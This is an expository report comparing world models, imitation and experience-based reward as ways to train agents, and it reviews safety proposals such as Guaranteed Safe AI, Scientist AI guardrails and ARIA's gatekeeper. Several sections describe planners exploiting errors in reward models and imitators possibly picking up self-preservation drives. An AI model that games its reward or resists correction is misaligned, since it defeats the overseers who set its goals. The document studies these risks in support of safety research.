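Other developers have invested in several approaches or chosen a different one. NVIDIA has built a cloned policy (GR00T), a world-action model (DreamZero) and a video generator (Cosmos). It sells processors for all of these approaches, and gains most if the one that succeeds needs a lot of computing. Physical Intelligence and Generalist AI have put more weight on demonstrations. They argue mainly that their policies keep improving with more demonstrations. That is evidence that cloning hasn't reached its limit, but neither company has shown that spending the same money on a world model would improve its policies less.

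### Learning from the agent's own experience

Laboratories increasingly train language models by letting them practise and rewarding correct results. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, said in 2025 that instead of teaching the model how to solve a problem, "we simply provide it with the right incentives". David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go programs, and Richard Sutton, who invented Dyna, quote this with approval in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect the experience agents generate themselves to far exceed human data in quantity.

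Silver and Sutton's leading example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. Mathematics is unusually well suited to this approach because a checker can grade every proof. Silver and Sutton also claim that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing", but they offer more argument than measurement to support this.

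Silver and Sutton distinguish between two kinds of reward. Most language models learn from *prejudgement*, in which an expert rates an action without seeing its result. A *grounded* reward comes from the result itself. For example, a chef who rates a cake recipe by reading it gives a prejudgement, while someone who eats the cake and rates it gives a grounded reward. Silver and Sutton argue that prejudgement limits an agent to ideas the expert already appreciates. A grounded rating can take much longer to get, since somebody has to bake the cake, but it may cost the developer nothing if a user was going to bake one anyway.

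People still have to decide which results matter. Silver and Sutton suggest a reward function that combines measurements according to the user's goal, such as heart rate, sleep and steps for someone who wants to get fitter. The user occasionally reports how satisfied they are, and those reports adjust the combination. If a watch takes a reading every minute and the user gives one rating a week, the agent gets 10,080 readings per rating. This requires much less feedback than rating every decision, but the agent can do harm for a week before the user's next rating.

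Silver and Sutton acknowledge that such agents would give people fewer chances to intervene and might be harder to interpret. They also see safety benefits, because an agent that keeps learning can notice that it's upsetting people and stop, and developers can gradually correct a bad reward function. That helps when people notice a mistake in time to undo it.

They also suggest that AI's self-improvement may be slowed by the time physical experience takes. A drug trial, for example, can't finish overnight. But they recommend that agents learn world models, and an accurate world model would reduce this delay by letting an agent replace slow trials with fast simulated ones.

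Silver gained a commercial interest in the essay's argument after it appeared. According to *Era of Experience* (2026), a post on a personal website, he has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, with a reported first funding round of about $1 billion.

### Keeping knowledge separate from goals

Several safety proposals favour learning a world model because this puts the agent's goals in a separate component, where people can inspect and change them. LeCun's position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes one version. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes another, called Guaranteed Safe AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a third, called Scientist AI.

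| Proposal | What observation teaches | What people supply | Is saving data part of the case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's architecture | How the world responds to actions | Fixed costs for the agent to minimise | Yes, he wants machines to learn as efficiently as animals |
| Guaranteed Safe AI | The parts of the world model that engineers can't write | A safety specification, and checks on the model | No, the aim is a guarantee |
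| Scientist AI | Theories that explain the data, with probabilities | Definitions of harm and limits on acceptable risk | Yes, alongside safety |

In LeCun's design, the agent searches for actions whose predicted results have the lowest total cost. Designers write one part of the cost, which training can't change. Another part, the critic, learns to predict future values of the written part, so it needs no human labels. In the warehouse, the designers might assign a cost of 1 to each move and 1,000 to touching a person. The approach works only for goals that someone can write down.

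Guaranteed Safe AI adds a *verifier*, which proves that the agent's behaviour meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the chance that it doesn't. The guarantee is only as good as the model. Suppose a proof covers $n$ steps and the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ on each one. Dalrymple and colleagues then put the chance that the agent really meets the specification at

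$$(1-\epsilon)^n \text{ or more.}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$, that is 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000.

People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do, rather than predicting what they will do, and requiring a proof of safety for each possibility. For example, a warehouse robot would have to be safe wherever a worker might step next. This requires no data about workers' habits, but the robot might have to move very slowly whenever someone is nearby.

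This approach saves little human labour. Dalrymple and colleagues say that proving even simple properties of software currently takes highly specialised work, although they hope AI systems will automate much of it. They also doubt that a system can reliably learn the specification from data, because the same data can fit many different goals.

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice came from ARIA, a research agency funded by the British government. It set out to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would understand the consequences of another agent's actions and keep that agent within agreed limits. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, wrote that he had stopped selecting teams to develop specialised machine learning for the programme. General-purpose models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire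 many of the necessary abilities anyway.

By May 2026 the agency had moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann also judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. She expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions. People still have to understand and check these, so human judgement about what a system should do is the scarce resource even in this programme.

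### A predictor with nothing to gain

Scientist AI is meant to predict and explain without pursuing goals. Its world model generates theories, and an "inference machine" uses them to answer questions with probabilities. Only the world model has to learn from real data, because the inference machine can train on unlimited practice questions that the world model generates. Bengio and colleagues argue that this could take much less real data than training a network directly on questions and answers. In Go, for instance, the rules fit on a page of code, but a program needs a large network to play well.

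The example is convincing for Go, where people wrote the rules, but a kitchen may have no such short description. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that model-based methods have generally been less successful when the model has to be learned. They add that ordinary training tends to produce overconfident models, which make model exploitation more likely. They therefore want the system to assign some probability to every plausible theory. If two theories explain the data equally well and only one predicts that an action will hurt somebody, the system should report about half the risk that this theory predicts, rather than assume the action is safe.

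Most text is a poor source of facts because people often write to persuade or please. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) therefore propose using software to rewrite the training data in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. If a supervisor wrote in an email on Monday that the fire exit was clear, the software would record that the supervisor wrote this on Monday. The predictor must then infer whether the exit was clear. Its training depends only on how well it explains a fixed dataset, not on what happens after someone uses a prediction, so it gets no reward for steering events.

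The predictor can also act as a guardrail for an agent. It estimates the probability of a specified harm if the agent acts, $p_1$, and if it does nothing, $p_0$. The guardrail blocks the action if

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} > \alpha$$

Suppose the threshold $\alpha$ is 1. An action that raises the risk from 0.1% to 1% scores 2.3, so the guardrail blocks it. An action that raises the risk from 10% to 20% scores 0.8 and goes ahead, even though it adds far more risk in absolute terms. Someone has to decide whether that is acceptable, because observation can't settle it.

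Bengio, Richardson and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that is dangerous even when its use is guarded. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in training favors this. The proof does not cover mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing, or deliberate misuse. The team specifies what the rewriting software must achieve but gives no finished algorithm, so nobody yet knows what resources the rewriting would require or how well it would work.

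A safe system needs more than an honest predictor. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviews 163 works and concludes that accurate prediction alone doesn't show that a world model is safe, because errors can also enter through memory, evaluation, execution or later updates. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls for learned world models that software can analyse formally. These measures require additional resources that a comparison of data requirements leaves out.

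### The safety case for imitation

The best safety argument for training behaviour directly is that an imitator mostly does what people do, while a planner searches for the plan that scores highest. Suppose a reward model badly overrates one plan in a thousand, at random. An imitator that carries out one typical plan has a 0.1% chance of picking an overrated one. A planner that compares all 1,024 five-move plans in the warehouse has a 64% chance of encountering at least one overrated plan, and will probably choose such a plan because of its inflated score.

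That protection is limited because a clone is still unpredictable in situations its training data doesn't cover, and people aren't always safe to copy. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues warn that a system trained to continue human writing may also learn human drives such as self-preservation. Bengio and Cohen add in a 2025 paper that an imitator could become much more capable than any person simply because developers can run many copies in parallel. Once developers improve an imitator with rewards, as they do with most language models, it also starts to exploit errors in those rewards.

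Researchers who favour planning can limit the damage in several ways. They can check each plan against several reward models, which takes more computing but no new labels. They can also penalise straying from recorded behaviour, as Dreamer 4 does. This needs no new labels either, but it requires recordings of competent behaviour, and a strong penalty leaves little benefit from planning.

People can also review plans before the agent acts. If a warehouse robot makes 1,000 trips a day and each review takes a minute, reviewing every plan costs about $333 a day at $20 an hour. If people review only the 2% that software flags as riskiest, the cost falls to about $7, but nobody sees the dangerous plans that the software fails to flag.

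### When knowledge grows faster than judgement

Cheap observational data could make errors in the reward model more dangerous. Suppose developers improve the warehouse's reward model until it badly overrates only one plan in a million. The chance that it badly overrates at least one of the 1,024 five-move plans falls from 64% to 0.1%. Then they buy more video, and the world model becomes accurate enough to plan 18 moves ahead. The reward model badly overrates roughly 69,000 of the 69 billion or so possible plans of that length. A real planner would search only a sample of them, but the better world model still gives it more chances to find an overrated plan.

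Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that a specification may have to be very accurate to remain reliable when a strong planner optimises for it. Bengio and Cohen also warn that a system with enough computing power could amplify a small ambiguity in its safety instructions. Neither argument depends on how much data training requires, which matters less than it may seem.

The raw price of DreamDojo's video would buy around 100,000 comparisons at $1 each, over 100 times as many as the simulated robot needed to learn its backflip. A developer who can afford the video can therefore afford many comparisons. The more serious problem is that extra comparisons may not help, either because they fit several different goals equally well or because the people making them can't tell whether an outcome is good. In those cases, the system's knowledge of the world can improve faster than its reward model,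 even if comparisons are free.

Developers can also ask for less optimisation. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that an agent can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep searching for a higher score. An example is "deliver the parcel by five o'clock and keep the exit clear", as opposed to "deliver as fast as possible". Better AI may also help improve the specifications by suggesting new ones, criticising them and finding cases in which two candidates conflict.

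### Whether a world model already knows what people want

John Wentworth made a more optimistic argument in his 2020 essay *Alignment by Default*. To predict people well, a system may need some internal concept of what they value, because their values affect what they do. If it learns that concept from observation, developers need only enough labels to pick it out from the system's other concepts, rather than enough to teach it from scratch. On this view, a system that learns better from observation needs fewer labels.

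The experiments with preference pretraining offer the argument some support, but the gains from scale didn't reliably extend to subjective tests of what people like, where it would be most useful.

The main difficulty, which Wentworth recognised, is that the labels may fit the wrong concept. A good model of warehouse staff would represent both "the fire exit is clear" and "the fire exit looks clear on camera", which agree in nearly every clip. If they differ in one clip in a thousand, 5,000 random clips include only about five that distinguish them. A person judging those five from the video will still approve whenever the exit looks clear, so the labels will favour the wrong concept however many the developer buys.

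The kind of grounded judgement Silver and Sutton recommend would help, because someone who walks to the exit can see whether it's blocked. Developers can reduce the number of visits by using the world model to search for situations in which the two concepts disagree. At $20 an hour, twenty ten-minute visits would cost about $67. But the search works only if the world model can represent a box hidden behind the shelf, and a model trained only on data from the same camera may not be able to.
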